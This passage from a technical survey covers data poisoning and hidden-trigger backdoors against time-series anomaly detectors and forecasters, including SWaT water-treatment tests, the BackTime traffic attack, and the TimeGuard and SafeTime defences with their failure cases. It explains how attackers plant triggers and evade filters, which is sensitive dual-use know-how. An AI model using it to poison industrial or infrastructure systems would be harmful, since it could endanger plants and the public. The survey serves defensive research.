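|---|---|---|
| Sequences of 2 readings | 5 | 8 |
| Sequences of 22 readings | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

The combination is much stronger than either part alone, especially against the larger change, but Kravchik and colleagues did not test it on plant data. These defences mostly delay an attacker. On artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the model accept any target within the network's output limits. However, a long attack gives operators more chances to notice it, and legitimate changes in the plant may undo the poisoning before it succeeds.

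The lower threshold makes the detector more likely to mistake rare but real events for attacks, which the SWaT tests could hardly show because the recording contains only one week of normal operation at a small testbed. A full-size plant might draw muddy river water after heavy rain, which would clog its filters faster and change several channels at once. If the detector flagged these readings as an attack at the 0.05 threshold, it would leave them out of its retraining and flag similar readings after the next heavy rain.

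### Attack data filed as normal: the 2026 benchmark

Poison can also enter the training data without passing an alarm check, for example through an edited historian or misfiled attack data. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues published a comparison of how 11 detectors cope with this on SWaT. They contaminated the normal training data in three ways:

- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack readings and treats them as normal.
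- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- Feature noise changes existing normal readings by small random amounts, typically 15% of each channel's standard deviation.

Contamination equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training set. At 1%, that is about 2,770 readings, or 46 minutes of data. Ozbek and colleagues ran every combination three times with different random choices, and set each detector's threshold on clean, labelled validation data.

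The table lists the detectors by F1 score after clean training. The worst score is the lowest average over the 12 kinds and amounts of contamination.

| Detector | Basis of the score | Clean F1 | Worst F1 | Attacks missed, clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Reconstruction of 30 successive readings | 0.881 | 0.439 | 20% |
| LOF (local outlier factor) | Density around the 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.216 | 14% |
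| ABOD | Angles to the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.200 | 20% |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of a single reading | 0.867 | 0.565 | 20% |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.848 | 0.200 | 23% |
| One-class SVM | A boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.746 | 29% |
| PCA | Departure from the main shared patterns | 0.813 | 0.768 | 31% |
| HBOS | Rarity of each channel's value | 0.771 | 0.764 | 34% |
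| CBLOF | Distance from clusters of normal data | 0.754 | 0.572 | 39% |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a reading by random splits | 0.733 | 0.733 | 42% |
| MCD | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 0.600 | 32% |

Random injection did the most damage overall, and a small amount was enough. At 1%, LOF fell from 0.876 to about 0.398, KNN from 0.848 to 0.335, ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305 and LSTM-AE from 0.881 to 0.440. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually and reached its lowest score at 10%. One-class SVM, PCA, HBOS and isolation forest never lost more than 0.068.

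LOF's worst F1 score is no better than the 0.22 that a detector would score by flagging every reading. About 12% of the test readings are attacks, so such a detector would have a precision of 12% and a recall of 100%.

Similarity-targeted injection often did less damage than random injection at low doses, but it severely damaged LOF, KNN and ABOD at 10%. It adds only readings from near the centre of the normal data, whereas random injection adds examples of many different attacks. Feature noise had almost no effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level. A steady false offset, or false changes coordinated across channels, could do far more harm.

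### Why neighbour-based detectors break

LOF, KNN and ABOD judge a reading by the few training points nearest to it. Suppose KNN uses the five nearest points, and the training set holds 10,000 tank levels, all between 500 and 800 mm. A false level of 1,000 mm is at least 200 mm from all of them, so KNN flags it. If someone then adds 100 readings between 998 and 1,002 mm, a contamination of 1%, the five nearest points are all within 2 mm and KNN treats the false level as normal. The original 10,000 readings no longer affect the result because none of them is among those five.

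The addition barely changes a detector that uses all the data at once. The average rises from 650 to 653.5 mm, so 1,000 mm is still far from it. For HBOS, levels near 1,000 mm would still be rare, at 1% of the training data.

LOF's sensitivity to nearby detail makes it very accurate on clean data but also vulnerable to contaminated training data. The more stable detectors miss more attacks, even when trained on clean data. One-class SVM, PCA, HBOS and isolation forest miss between 29% and 42% of attack readings, compared with 14% for LOF. Contamination did not lower isolation forest's score, but PCA's lowest score was still higher than isolation forest's highest.

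The test design probably exaggerates the collapse. For all detectors except LSTM-AE, Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random between training and testing, so one second of an attack could be in the training data and the next in the test data. LOF and KNN each trained on a sample of 50,000 readings. At 1% contamination, that sample would include about 500 attack readings, or one for every two minutes of recorded attack. Many test readings would then closely resemble training readings from the same attack. The detectors might still catch an entirely new attack, because the training data would contain no readings from it.

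*Antidote* had already shown that poisoning can distort a PCA detector, and the slides for *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* describe PCA as extremely sensitive. PCA's good result in the benchmark is compatible with these findings, because the benchmark adds recorded attack readings that nobody designed to mislead PCA. The result shows that PCA performs well with misfiled data, but not how it would perform against an attacker who targets the patterns it learns.

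Clean validation data helped every detector in the benchmark. The results might be worse if contamination also reached the data used to set the thresholds, which could easily happen in a plant that draws its training and threshold-setting data from one historian. On the other hand, the benchmark didn't check data for alarms before training on it. LOF trained on clean data catches 86% of attack readings, so an earlier version trained on clean data would probably have removed most of the injected ones. Ozbek and colleagues tested only one plant and didn't tune all the detectors equally, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

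### Honest drift and false drift

An alarm check screens out sudden changes, whether real or faked. The table shows this for a detector with a threshold of 0.2. In the last column, the detector retrains every week on readings that raised no alarm and fully adapts to them.

| Change in the readings | Never retrained | Retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|
| A filter clogs and pressure rises by 0.05 a week for ten weeks | False flags from week 5 | Follows the change |
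| An attacker adds 0.05 a week for ten weeks | Catches the attack from week 5 | Accepts every false reading |
| A new pump raises the flow by 0.5 in a day | False flags from the first day | False flags from the first day, without end |
| An attacker adds 0.5 in a day | Catches the attack at once | Catches the attack at once |

Retraining helps with the clogged filter and hurts with the slow attack, although the numbers in those two rows are identical. It doesn't help with the new pump, because the detector never learns from readings it has flagged. A line outage would cause the same problem on the power grid.

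Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, which halts updates when false alarms rise, is one way to tell the two kinds of drift apart. After a real change in the process, an updated model should fit new honest data better than the old model did, whereas after a poisoning attack it should fit honest data worse and raise more false alarms. Kloft and Laskov measured the false-alarm rate on 500 web requests kept out of training. A detector that normally flagged 0.1% of honest requests could use a limit of 0.5% without halting updates needlessly when an attacker had only a small share of the traffic.

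However, their theory assumes that honest data always comes from the same distribution, and the held-out requests came from the same recording as the rest. The tests therefore contained false drift but no deliberate honest drift, so they can't show how well the safeguard separates the two. The safeguard could easily fail with the clogged filter. After ten weeks, a correctly updated model predicts a pressure 0.5 higher than before, so it would flag every reading in a reference set from the first week, and the safeguard would undo the correct update.

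Newer reference data would solve that problem only if someone knew it was free of tampering, and readings from the suspect sensor can't establish that. Checking the retrained detector for false alarms on normal data would also miss attacks like those on SWaT. Kravchik and colleagues counted a poisoning attempt as successful only if the retrained detector raised no such alarms, and when an attack began to cause them, their software added clean readings until they stopped.

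## Hidden triggers in traffic, weather and electricity forecasters

Much of the poison in the water-treatment benchmark consisted of recorded attacks treated as normal data. An attacker can steer a forecaster with much less conspicuous training data by planting a backdoor. Unlike gradual poisoning, a backdoor leaves ordinary forecasts unchanged and alters the forecast only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary accuracy checks therefore reveal little, and the planted readings need not be extreme.

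*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended hidden-trigger attacks from classifiers to models that forecast many channels at once. Its example of the risk is traffic lights. Several cities time their lights using traffic forecasts, so someone who controlled the forecasts could cause jams.

### A trigger followed by a target

The BackTime attack overwrites two successive stretches of readings in each chosen channel. The first is the trigger, four readings long in the main tests, and the second is the target pattern, seven readings long. BackTime adds both to the last untouched reading so that they start from the current level of the series.

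Suppose a road sensor has just counted 100 vehicles. In the training data, the attacker might write 104, 97, 103 and 96 as the trigger, then 110, 120, 130, 140, 130, 120 and 110 as the target. A forecaster trained on hundreds of such pairs learns to predict a surge after the trigger. Once the model is in use, the attacker can make it forecast a false surge by falsifying only four live readings, which is called false data injection.

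BackTime uses a neural network to generate the triggers from the recent history of the targeted channels and how those channels move together. It trains this network against a stand-in forecaster, updating the two in turn. It strictly limits the trigger's size and uses a penalty to push its changes toward a sum of zero, as in the example, so that the trigger resembles ordinary fluctuation.

The tests included PEMS03, a public dataset of traffic flow recorded every five minutes by 358 sensors in California. The attacker poisoned 30% of the channels at 3% of the time steps. Averaged over three forecasting models, the gap between the forecast and the attacker's target was 35.6 for models trained on clean data, compared with 17.5 for poisoned models that saw the trigger. The error on normal inputs rose only from 17.3 to 18.2, which an operator could easily attribute to chance.

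### Poison at the hardest moments

BackTime plants its poison at the moments that a clean model predicts worst. To find out which moments were most vulnerable, Lin and colleagues sorted those in the PEMS03 traffic dataset into ten groups by the clean model's error and planted the same simple trigger in one group at a time. The attack worked better in the groups with larger errors.

The attack overwrites sensor readings at the moments a model predicts worst, which probably include real rare events such as a motorway crash or a sudden storm. Some of these events may therefore be missing from the data before any filter runs. A filter that allows large residuals at those moments also lets the poison through, and a stricter one removes the remaining real events along with it.

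Because training windows overlap, the poison reaches many of them. By the formula given earlier, a run of 11 altered readings enters 34 windows when the history and the forecast each have 12 steps. Only one of these windows has the whole trigger in its history and the whole target in its forecast. Six more have the whole trigger and part of the target, and the other 27 contain fragments.

The training part of PEMS03 has about 15,700 time steps, so a poisoning rate of 3% means about 470 poisoning events. If these were spread evenly, they would affect almost every training window, and about a third of the readings in each attacked channel would be false. In practice, the events cluster. Obioma and colleagues found that 85% of the events aimed at one forecaster in an electricity dataset fell within the same four hours of the day. Even so, a defender who discarded every affected window could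 lose much of the training data.

### The test against anomaly detectors

People can't reliably spot altered time series by eye, so Lin and colleagues measured stealth with two neural-network anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD. They trained the detectors on clean data, then tested them on finding the poisoned moments in five data sets. They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned moment gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one; random guessing gives 0.5.

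USAD scored between 0.50 and 0.54. GDN scored 0.53 or 0.54 on four of the data sets and 0.645 on the fifth, which contains weather readings. Lin and colleagues describe these results as close to random guessing, which is fair for most of them, though GDN did detect some signal in the weather data. Both detectors were trained on data known to be clean, which many defenders don't have. But they look for departures from normal behaviour, and the most unusual feature of the poison is that it repeats.

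### Thirteen defences from other fields

In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 existing backdoor defences, most of them designed for image classifiers, to forecasting. The table shows some of their results against BackTime on PEMS03, averaged over three forecasters. The triggered error is the gap between the forecast and the attacker's target when the trigger is present, so a good defence makes it large while keeping the clean error small.

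| Defence | Needs data known to be clean | Clean error | Triggered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Spectral signatures | No | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | No | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| Defensive backdoor (PDB) | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | No | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Spectral signatures is an outlier filter that works on a model's internal representation of each example instead of the raw readings. Within each class, it finds the direction in which the representations vary most, scores every example by how far it lies along that direction, and removes those with the highest scores. Forecasting has no classes, so Nguyen and colleagues first sorted the windows into clusters. The filter raised the error on clean data by 6% and hardly weakened the backdoor.

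They attribute this failure to dilution. The filter gives each window a single score for all its channels, while the attacker alters only some of them. Suppose a window has 100 channels, each with an anomaly score of about 1, and the average score normally varies between 0.8 and 1.2 during the day. If an attacker raises five channels to a score of 3, the average rises only to 1.1. Those five would stand out if the filter scored each channel separately. A threshold low enough to catch the poisoned window would also remove many clean ones, and removing the poisoned window would discard its 95 good channels along with the five bad ones.

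Anti-backdoor learning identifies poisoned examples by their training loss, the model's error on the data it is trained on. A classifier usually learns poisoned images faster than clean ones because the trigger is a simple shortcut to a single label, so an early drop in loss reveals them. In the forecasters, the losses of poisoned and clean windows became similar within the first few passes through the data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons. A forecaster learns to match a continuous curve rather than pick a label, and it can fit the planted curves about as well as real ones. The many windows that contain only fragments of poison are also hard to predict, which makes poisoned and clean data even harder to distinguish by loss.

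Fine-pruning and the defensive backdoor helped somewhat, but both need a set of clean examples. The defensive backdoor also worked well only if the defender knew the length of the attacker's trigger. Three other methods check live inputs for triggers. The best had an average AUC of only 0.55, and the three made forecasting 4 to 100 times slower.

### A pool of trusted windows for each channel

TimeGuard, the defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose, makes a separate decision for every channel in every window. If a window contains poison in one channel, the model can still learn from the others. The method works as follows:

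1. Train a second model to run backwards and reconstruct the history from the readings that followed it. For each channel, select the 20% of windows that it reconstructs best. An attacker builds a link from trigger to target, which need not work in reverse.
2. For each channel, measure how closely each window resembles its nearest neighbours, giving most weight to the readings around the start of the forecast. Select the 20% of windows with the least similar neighbours.
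3. Train the forecaster for ten passes, using only windows that are in both selections.
4. Over the next 90 passes, let this pool grow to half of all windows. At each pass, take the windows with the least similar neighbours as candidates, and drop the fifth to a third of them that the forecaster currently fits worst.

The second step flags windows that have close copies, whereas the usual outlier filter flags unusual ones. To justify this, Nguyen and colleagues use a simplified model to derive an upper limit on the gap between the forecast and the attacker's target. The limit falls as the poisoned histories become more alike. This shows that similar poisoned histories help an attack, but not that an attack needs them.

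Removing TimeGuard's channel-by-channel decisions brought the triggered error on PEMS03 back down to 14.9, almost as low as with no defence. With them, TimeGuard also did well on weather data, where it raised the triggered error from 15.9 to 66.5 without reducing clean accuracy. It did much less well on electricity transformer readings, where the triggered error rose from 0.81 to 1.44 and the clean error rose by 14%.

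On unpoisoned PEMS03 data, TimeGuard raised the average error by about 2%, and the error of the most affected forecaster by 6.5%. These averages don't show what happens to rare events. A storm that occurs once has no close copies, so it should become a candidate in the fourth step. But the forecaster will probably fit it badly, which would lead TimeGuard to drop it.

Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that if an attacker uses a common shape, such as a steady rise, as trigger and target, the filter must either remove many genuine rises or leave the backdoor in place. Ordinary noise can also defeat the search for close copies. When Obioma and colleagues added increasing amounts of natural variation to every planted trigger and target in PEMS03, the share of attacks that succeeded despite TimeGuard rose from 14% to 87%.

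### The shift that a backdoor has to teach

Obioma and colleagues developed SafeTime, a defence that looks for poison in the targets, the readings that the model learns to predict. An attacker can disguise the trigger in many ways, but the model must still learn from the training data what to forecast after it.

They state this as a proposition about models trained to minimise squared error. Let X be a history that contains the trigger, Y₀ the readings that would naturally have followed, and Δ the change that the attacker made to them. The best possible forecast f*(X) then satisfies

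f*(X) − E[Y₀ | X] = E[Δ | X],

where E[· | X] is the average over all cases with that history. In words, the trigger moves the forecast by exactly the average change that the attacker made after it.

The proof uses the fact that the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. After a triggered history X, the recorded outcome is Y₀ + Δ, so the best forecast is E[Y₀ + Δ | X] = E[Y₀ | X] + E[Δ | X]. If the second term is zero, the forecast is the natural one and there is no backdoor.

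Suppose the natural next reading is 100 and the attacker writes 125, 130 and 135 after three copies of the trigger. The model learns to forecast 130. Varying the values hides the pattern a little, but they still have to average 30 above the natural reading. If the attacker wrote 130 half the time and 70 the other half, after histories that the model couldn't tell apart, the model would learn to forecast 100 and the attack would fail.

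The proposition shows that a shared shift must exist, but not that a defender can distinguish it from natural variation. It also doesn't apply exactly to the main tests, in which the forecasters used a loss similar to the Huber norm. Obioma and colleagues therefore retrained one forecaster with squared error, and SafeTime worked about as well against BackTime as it had in the main tests.

### How SafeTime finds the shift

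BackTime reuses one target shape, so its planted targets match one another perfectly once their levels are aligned, with a correlation of 1.000. But clean data also repeats itself. In the electricity data, a clean stretch had a typical correlation of between 0.72 and 0.98 with the same hours of the next day. SafeTime therefore looks for shapes that recur more than the time of day can explain. It has six steps:

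1. *Find candidate moments.* SafeTime compares each movement with others at the same time of day and keeps the unusual ones. It does this for single channels and for groups of channels that move together or are often extreme at the same moments.
2. *Compare with other days.* It measures how well the readings around these moments match a common shape. It then moves each moment by a random whole number of days, measures the match again, and repeats this 200 times.
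3. *Find the channels responsible.* It tests each channel against a shape calculated from the other channels in the group, so that no channel can incriminate itself. It also compares each channel's score with the scores of channels outside the group.
4. *Confirm.* It predicts each suspect channel from channels that are not under suspicion, and checks whether the shape is still there in the residuals.
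5. *Relabel.* It replaces all the targets of a flagged channel with estimates based on the unflagged channels at the same moments.
6. *Train.* The forecaster learns from the original histories and the new targets.

Suppose a planted shape has an average match of 0.90 at the candidate moments, while the 200 shifted versions average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The score is (0.90 − 0.10)/0.05, or 16. A morning rush hour might also match at 0.90, but its shifted versions would average about 0.88 because most days have a rush hour. With a standard deviation of 0.02, its score would be 1.

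The fifth step repairs data, as the methods for faulty sensors do, but it changes only the values the model learns to predict. A history that contains the trigger stays in the data, now followed by an estimate of ordinary behaviour, so SafeTime can break the link between the trigger and what follows it without finding the trigger. This works only if other channels contain enough information to make the estimate. They usually do in the traffic and electricity data, where they explain more than 90% of the variation in a typical channel. But in the weather data, they explain less than half of the variation in four of the 21 channels.

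### Results against BackTime

Obioma and colleagues count an attack as successful when the triggered forecast is closer to the attacker's target than to the actual value. This sometimes happens by chance, so they subtract the success rate of the same model without the trigger and call the difference the implanted effect. Over five data sets and six forecasters, BackTime's mean success rate was 0.795 with the trigger and 0.151 without it, an implanted effect of 0.644. SafeTime reduced the effect to 0.013, compared with the 0.011 that a defender who knew exactly which readings were false would have reached.

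| Defence | Attack success | Change in clean error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the received data | 0.783 | +2.9% |
| Averaging over noisy copies of the input | 0.776 | +1.4% |
| TimeGuard | 0.311 | +3.9% |
| SafeTime | 0.138 | −8.0% |

They also tried a plain outlier filter, a mask that excludes outlying steps in each channel from the training loss. They used the strictest setting that kept the forecasting error within 5% of the undefended model's, and left out cases where no setting did. Attack success was 0.896 with the mask and 0.893 without it. Dilution can't explain this failure, because the mask works channel by channel. A more likely reason is that BackTime starts its patterns at the current level and limits their size, so few of the planted steps are outliers.

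The fall in clean error comes mostly from the electricity data, where the poison had made ordinary forecasts much worse. SafeTime reduced the error there by 30%, but it was still higher than for models trained on clean data.

SafeTime also worked well against an attacker who knew the algorithm and could test each poison on a private copy. This attacker varied the target shapes but kept the shared shift. In one version, the direction of the shift depended on how the channel had been moving, so the shifts averaged about zero overall but not after any given kind of history. SafeTime still found nearly every attacked channel. When the attacker instead changed the channels at different times, SafeTime missed many of them, but the implanted effect was below 0.05 even with no defence.

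### What other days and other channels add

Obioma and colleagues removed parts of the detector one at a time. They tested each version on poisoned data with 2,765 attacked channels in total and on the five clean data sets, which have 1,177 channels.

| Version | Attacked channels found | False flags, poisoned data | False flags, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2,759 | 124 | 16 |
| Candidates chosen without regard to time of day | 2,763 | 394 | 42 |
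| Scores not compared with other channels | 2,765 | 965 | 213 |
| No confirmation or expansion from residuals | 2,755 | 173 | 47 |
| No search for shapes shared between channels | 915 | 9 | 11 |

Matching the time of day barely helps find more poison, but it prevents most of the false flags that ordinary daily movements would cause. This test changed only how candidates were chosen and kept the second step's comparison with other days, so the effect of that comparison remains unmeasured. Comparing scores between channels matters even more, because without it SafeTime flags 18% of the clean channels instead of 1.4%.

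SafeTime relies on the attacker poisoning several channels in the same way at the same moments. Without the search for shared shapes, it finds only a third of the attacked channels (last row).

### Backdoors that survived

The attacker who could run SafeTime privately exploited this dependence. In the electricity data, SafeTime found 95 of the 96 attacked channels. The attacker restored those 95 to their clean values and kept the poison in the last one. In two versions of this attack, SafeTime reduced the implanted effect only from 0.542 to 0.495 and from 0.565 to 0.559. It flagged three unpoisoned channels in the first version and two in the second, but missed the poisoned channel in both.

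The attacker lost 95 channels to get one through, and couldn't choose which one. That lack of choice would matter little to someone who wanted to disrupt any one forecast, but a lot to someone targeting a particular substation. On the other four data sets, no attacked channel got through.

A second single-channel backdoor survived in PEMS03, where the attacker used few poisoning events and a small trigger. Its implanted effect was only 0.135. SafeTime missed the backdoor and barely reduced attack success, from 0.232 to 0.228, while TimeGuard reduced it to 0.164. Poisoning only one channel isn't enough to evade SafeTime, which flagged the right channel in all 15 of the more ordinary single-channel attacks.

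SafeTime can also fail when the attacker controls too many channels, because it relies on most of them being unpoisoned. Obioma and colleagues tested that limit by poisoning half of the channels. SafeTime usually still worked, but in electricity data poisoned to target one forecaster, it found only one of the 160 attacked channels and left an implanted effect of 0.949. TimeGuard reduced the effect to 0.007 in the same case.

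### False flags on clean weather data

SafeTime flagged at most three channels in each of the clean traffic and electricity data sets, and average forecasting error on those sets rose by no more than 0.22%. In the clean weather data, it flagged eight of 21 channels, and average error rose by 4.40%.

The change in error varied widely among the six forecasters in this average. Informer's error rose by 37.3%, another model's fell by 13.0%, and the other four changed by less than 3% in either direction. Without Informer, the average error would have fallen by about 2%. The same false flags can therefore be harmless or very damaging depending on which model is trained on the relabelled data, and a defender with no clean data for comparison may not notice the damage.

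False flags do more harm when there are few channels, because each one leaves fewer channels for estimating the flagged ones. Another attack on the weather data, called DEBA-MTS, poisoned six channels. SafeTime flagged all six but also nine clean ones, which left six channels to estimate the other 15. It removed the backdoor, but the error on normal inputs tripled, from 10.1 to 30.3.

### Real events that recur on irregular days

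SafeTime is kinder than most outlier filters to an event that happens only once. It needs at least three similar moments before it can test a shape, so a single great storm can't cause a flag. The storm is still at risk if its channel gets flagged for another reason, because SafeTime then replaces every target in that channel. (A separate rule, meant for codes that stand for missing values, leaves out readings far beyond a channel's usual range. It affected 0.065% of the weather examples and none in the other data sets.)

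Events that recur, but not every day, are most at risk. Suppose a stadium near ten of the traffic sensors hosts 12 evening matches during the 55 days of training data. Each match causes a similar surge at those ten sensors, unusual for that time of day. If the readings fit a common shape at 0.9 on match days and 0 on other days, the versions moved to random days average about 0.2, because roughly one in five lands on another match day. Their standard deviation is about 0.11, so the matches score between six and seven.

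The later steps would probably leave the stadium's ten sensors flagged. Distant sensors show no surge, so comparing scores between channels makes these ten stand out more. Predictions from the distant sensors also miss the surge, so it remains in the residuals. SafeTime would then replace the targets at all ten sensors with estimates from the rest of the network, where traffic was ordinary. The forecaster would learn to predict ordinary traffic after the first sign of match traffic, and would be wrong on every match night.

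An event that affects the whole network, such as a public holiday, is less likely to be wrongly flagged because it also appears in the other channels, which can be used to explain it. Weekly events are harder to judge. SafeTime matches the time of day but not the day of the week, so a Saturday market could look much like the football matches. Ordinary weekly patterns seem to cause few false alarms, though, since SafeTime flagged only five of 835 channels in the clean traffic data.

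Obioma and colleagues report no trial with a known real event that recurs on irregular days. The eight flagged weather channels may contain such events, since passing fronts and showers produce similar changes at irregular intervals, but the published results don't identify what recurred in them. In the closest experiment, the researchers planted BackTime's triggers in 107 traffic channels but left the targets unaltered, so the data contained a recurring, synchronised wobble and almost no backdoor. The implanted effect was 0.023, and SafeTime flagged all 107 channels.

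## What a filter that sees only the data cannot decide

SafeTime would probably mistake the football matches for a backdoor because an attacker could have produced the same traffic counts. When a real event and an attack leave identical readings, no filter can separate them. Statisticians have worked out how much error this makes unavoidable and which assumptions reduce it.

### Two rivers with the same record

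Suppose a river gauge normally reads about 2.0 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, but 1% of its readings are 3.0 m, ten standard deviations higher. The river may really flood 1% of the time, or it may never flood and an attacker may have replaced 1% of the readings. The true mean level is 2.01 m in the first case and 2.00 m in the second, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

The readings have the same distribution for both rivers, so any filter must treat them the same way. Dropping the high readings gives the correct estimate for the second river but not for the first. An estimate halfway between, 2.005 m, is off by half a centimetre in either case, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error. A longer record doesn't help, because the share of high readings stays at 1% for both rivers.

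Half a centimetre hardly matters for the mean. But a flood forecaster needs to know how often the river reaches 3.0 m, and the answer is either never or three to four days a year.

Real floods rise and fall over hours, so a filter could detect false readings scattered at random. The attacker can avoid this by copying the shape of an old flood, and the argument then applies to whole records instead of single readings. It also holds approximately when the two worlds differ slightly. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, use the standard result that a detector's average error is at least (1 − TV)/2. If TV is 0.1, even the best detector is wrong at least 45% of the time, compared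 with 50% for guessing.

The undetectable change to power-grid readings is an exact case of this, since the false readings match another possible state of the grid.

An attacker can also lower real flood readings to an ordinary level. The record then looks like an unaltered record from a calmer river, with no outliers to flag. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) show in *Robust multivariate mean estimation* that, for a single quantity with finite variance, lowering the real extremes this way damages an estimate of the mean about as much as any attack can.

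### The error that no filter can remove

The usual way to describe partly false data is Huber's contamination model, from the same Peter Huber as the Huber norm. It assumes that the readings come from the mixture

(1 − ε) × honest distribution + ε × any distribution the attacker likes,

where ε is the contamination rate. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, also describe a stronger attacker, who inspects the honest sample and then replaces a share ε of it. Under either model, the error in the estimated mean generally doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulates. How large it remains depends on what the designer can assume about honest readings.

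Suppose the designer knows only that their variance is at most σ². A share ε of readings at a distance D from the rest adds about εD² to the variance, so such readings could be honest as long as D is no more than about σ/√ε. They shift the mean by εD, which is then σ√ε. With ε at 1%, D is 10σ and the shift is 0.1σ, as in the river example. (Strictly, σ includes the floods, which raise the river's standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.14 m, but the bound ignores constant factors like this.)

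If honest readings follow a normal distribution, a reading ten standard deviations out is practically impossible, and a filter can safely drop it. The attacker then has to hide false readings among ordinary ones, where each has little effect. According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), if a fraction ε of the readings is false, contamination can make two distributions indistinguishable when their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). The attacker adds readings wherever one distribution falls short of the other, until the combined distributions match. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and a small ε, this works if their means are up to about 2.5σε apart. An estimate midway between the means is off by about 1.25σε, the limit given in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017).

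The table shows how the unavoidable error grows with the contamination rate, ignoring constant factors. The middle column covers distributions whose exact shape is unknown but whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

| Contamination rate | Normal distribution: σε | Light tails, shape unknown: σε√log(1/ε) | Only the variance bounded: σ√ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001σ | 0.0003σ | 0.01σ |
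| 1% | 0.01σ | 0.02σ | 0.1σ |
| 10% | 0.1σ | 0.15σ | 0.32σ |

A defender who wants to make the error ten times smaller must cut contamination tenfold if the data is normally distributed, but a hundredfold if it is only known to have bounded variance. A similar limit applies to fitted models. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) gives an unavoidable error of order σε for linear regression on normally distributed data.

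Heavy tails make defence harder because an attacker can change the mean substantially by altering only the rarest values. Rainfall and river flow have much heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a filter that assumes normality will discard real floods. Allowing for heavy tails avoids this but lets false floods through. The best evidence about the tail is the record of past extremes, but those are the readings that may be poisoned.

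A more sophisticated filter wouldn't help much, because a simple one already comes within a constant factor of the limit. Lugosi and Mendelson's estimator uses half of the data to find a low and a high cut-off, moves any reading in the other half that falls outside them to the nearer cut-off, and averages that half. To guard against 1% contamination, it clips at least 8% of the readings at each end. On the river record, it would count every 3.0 m reading as roughly 2.15 m. This gives a reliable mean, but a model trained on the clipped readings would have no flood levels to learn from.

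### What changes when readings depend on earlier ones

The bounds above assume independent readings. In a time series, real extremes come in runs, so a small share of the readings can contain all the important events. One per cent of a year is 3.65 days, which may cover every major storm.

Dependence also spreads the damage. Suppose a model predicts that each hour's deviation from normal will be 0.9 times the last one. If the river is at its normal level and an attacker adds 1.0 m to one reading, the residual is +1.0 m at that hour and −0.9 m at the next. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, allow for this doubling when they estimate a linear model of n channels from a single record. They prove that the error of one of their estimators is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

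√(k/T) + √(ns/T),

where T is the length of the record, s the number of corrupted times and k the number of non-zero coefficients in the model. The first term shrinks as the record grows. The second does not if a fixed share of the times is corrupted, because s/T then stays constant.

The proof allows arbitrary false values but assumes that the attacker chose when to insert them without looking at the data. It also requires a strictly stable system, in which disturbances die away.

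The choice of times matters just as much for the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity. The Kalman filter predicts the next state from a known model, then corrects the prediction with the new reading. A single wild reading can throw it off by any amount. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, developed a robust version for an attacker who controls each reading with probability η, for any η below one half. They compare it with an ideal filter that knows which readings are false. The average excess error is at most about

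C η log(1/η) × (m + d(σ²/τ²) log log T),

where m is the number of readings at each step, d the number of state variables, σ² the variance of the process noise, τ² that of the measurement noise, and C a constant that depends on the system. The excess disappears as η approaches zero and hardly grows with the length of the record, since log log T is only 2.6 for a million steps.

This guarantee is strong, but it depends on strong assumptions. The system must be linear with normally distributed noise, and the designer must know its equations. The system's state must be recoverable from the readings within a limited number of steps, and the readings the attacker controls must be selected at random.

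Chen and colleagues show what happens without that last assumption. Suppose a level moves randomly by about 1 cm per step for 10,000 steps, and an attacker can falsify 1% of the readings and choose when to do so. The attacker waits until the last 200 steps, simulates a second random path from the true level, and reports it at 100 of those steps. The record now contains two interleaved paths, each with half of the readings, and no filter can tell from the data which is real. By the end the paths are typically 20 cm apart, so any estimate is at least 10 cm from one of them. If the times had been random, the attacker would have controlled only about two of those 200 readings.

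It is reasonable to assume that many faults happen at random times, but not that attacks do. The suspected tampering in Paris happened on the evenings when it would pay, and BackTime targets the moments when a model's predictions are worst.

Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes*, assume that the attacker can react to the data but attacks at each step with a probability below one half. They fit a model with the Huber loss and a threshold μ. Under this assumption, the error stays within a constant multiple of μ. A smaller μ therefore protects better against attacks, but if μ is too small, the method can't average out ordinary noise. They recommend the smallest μ that still leaves a reasonable share of ordinary disturbances within μ/2 of zero.

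Their attacks disturb the system itself rather than the readings, and the theory treats attacks and ordinary noise separately. For non-linear models, it also requires ordinary noise to be symmetric. River levels often rise quickly and fall slowly, so the method could underestimate the effect of rain even without an attacker.

### Certified defences and the attacks that followed

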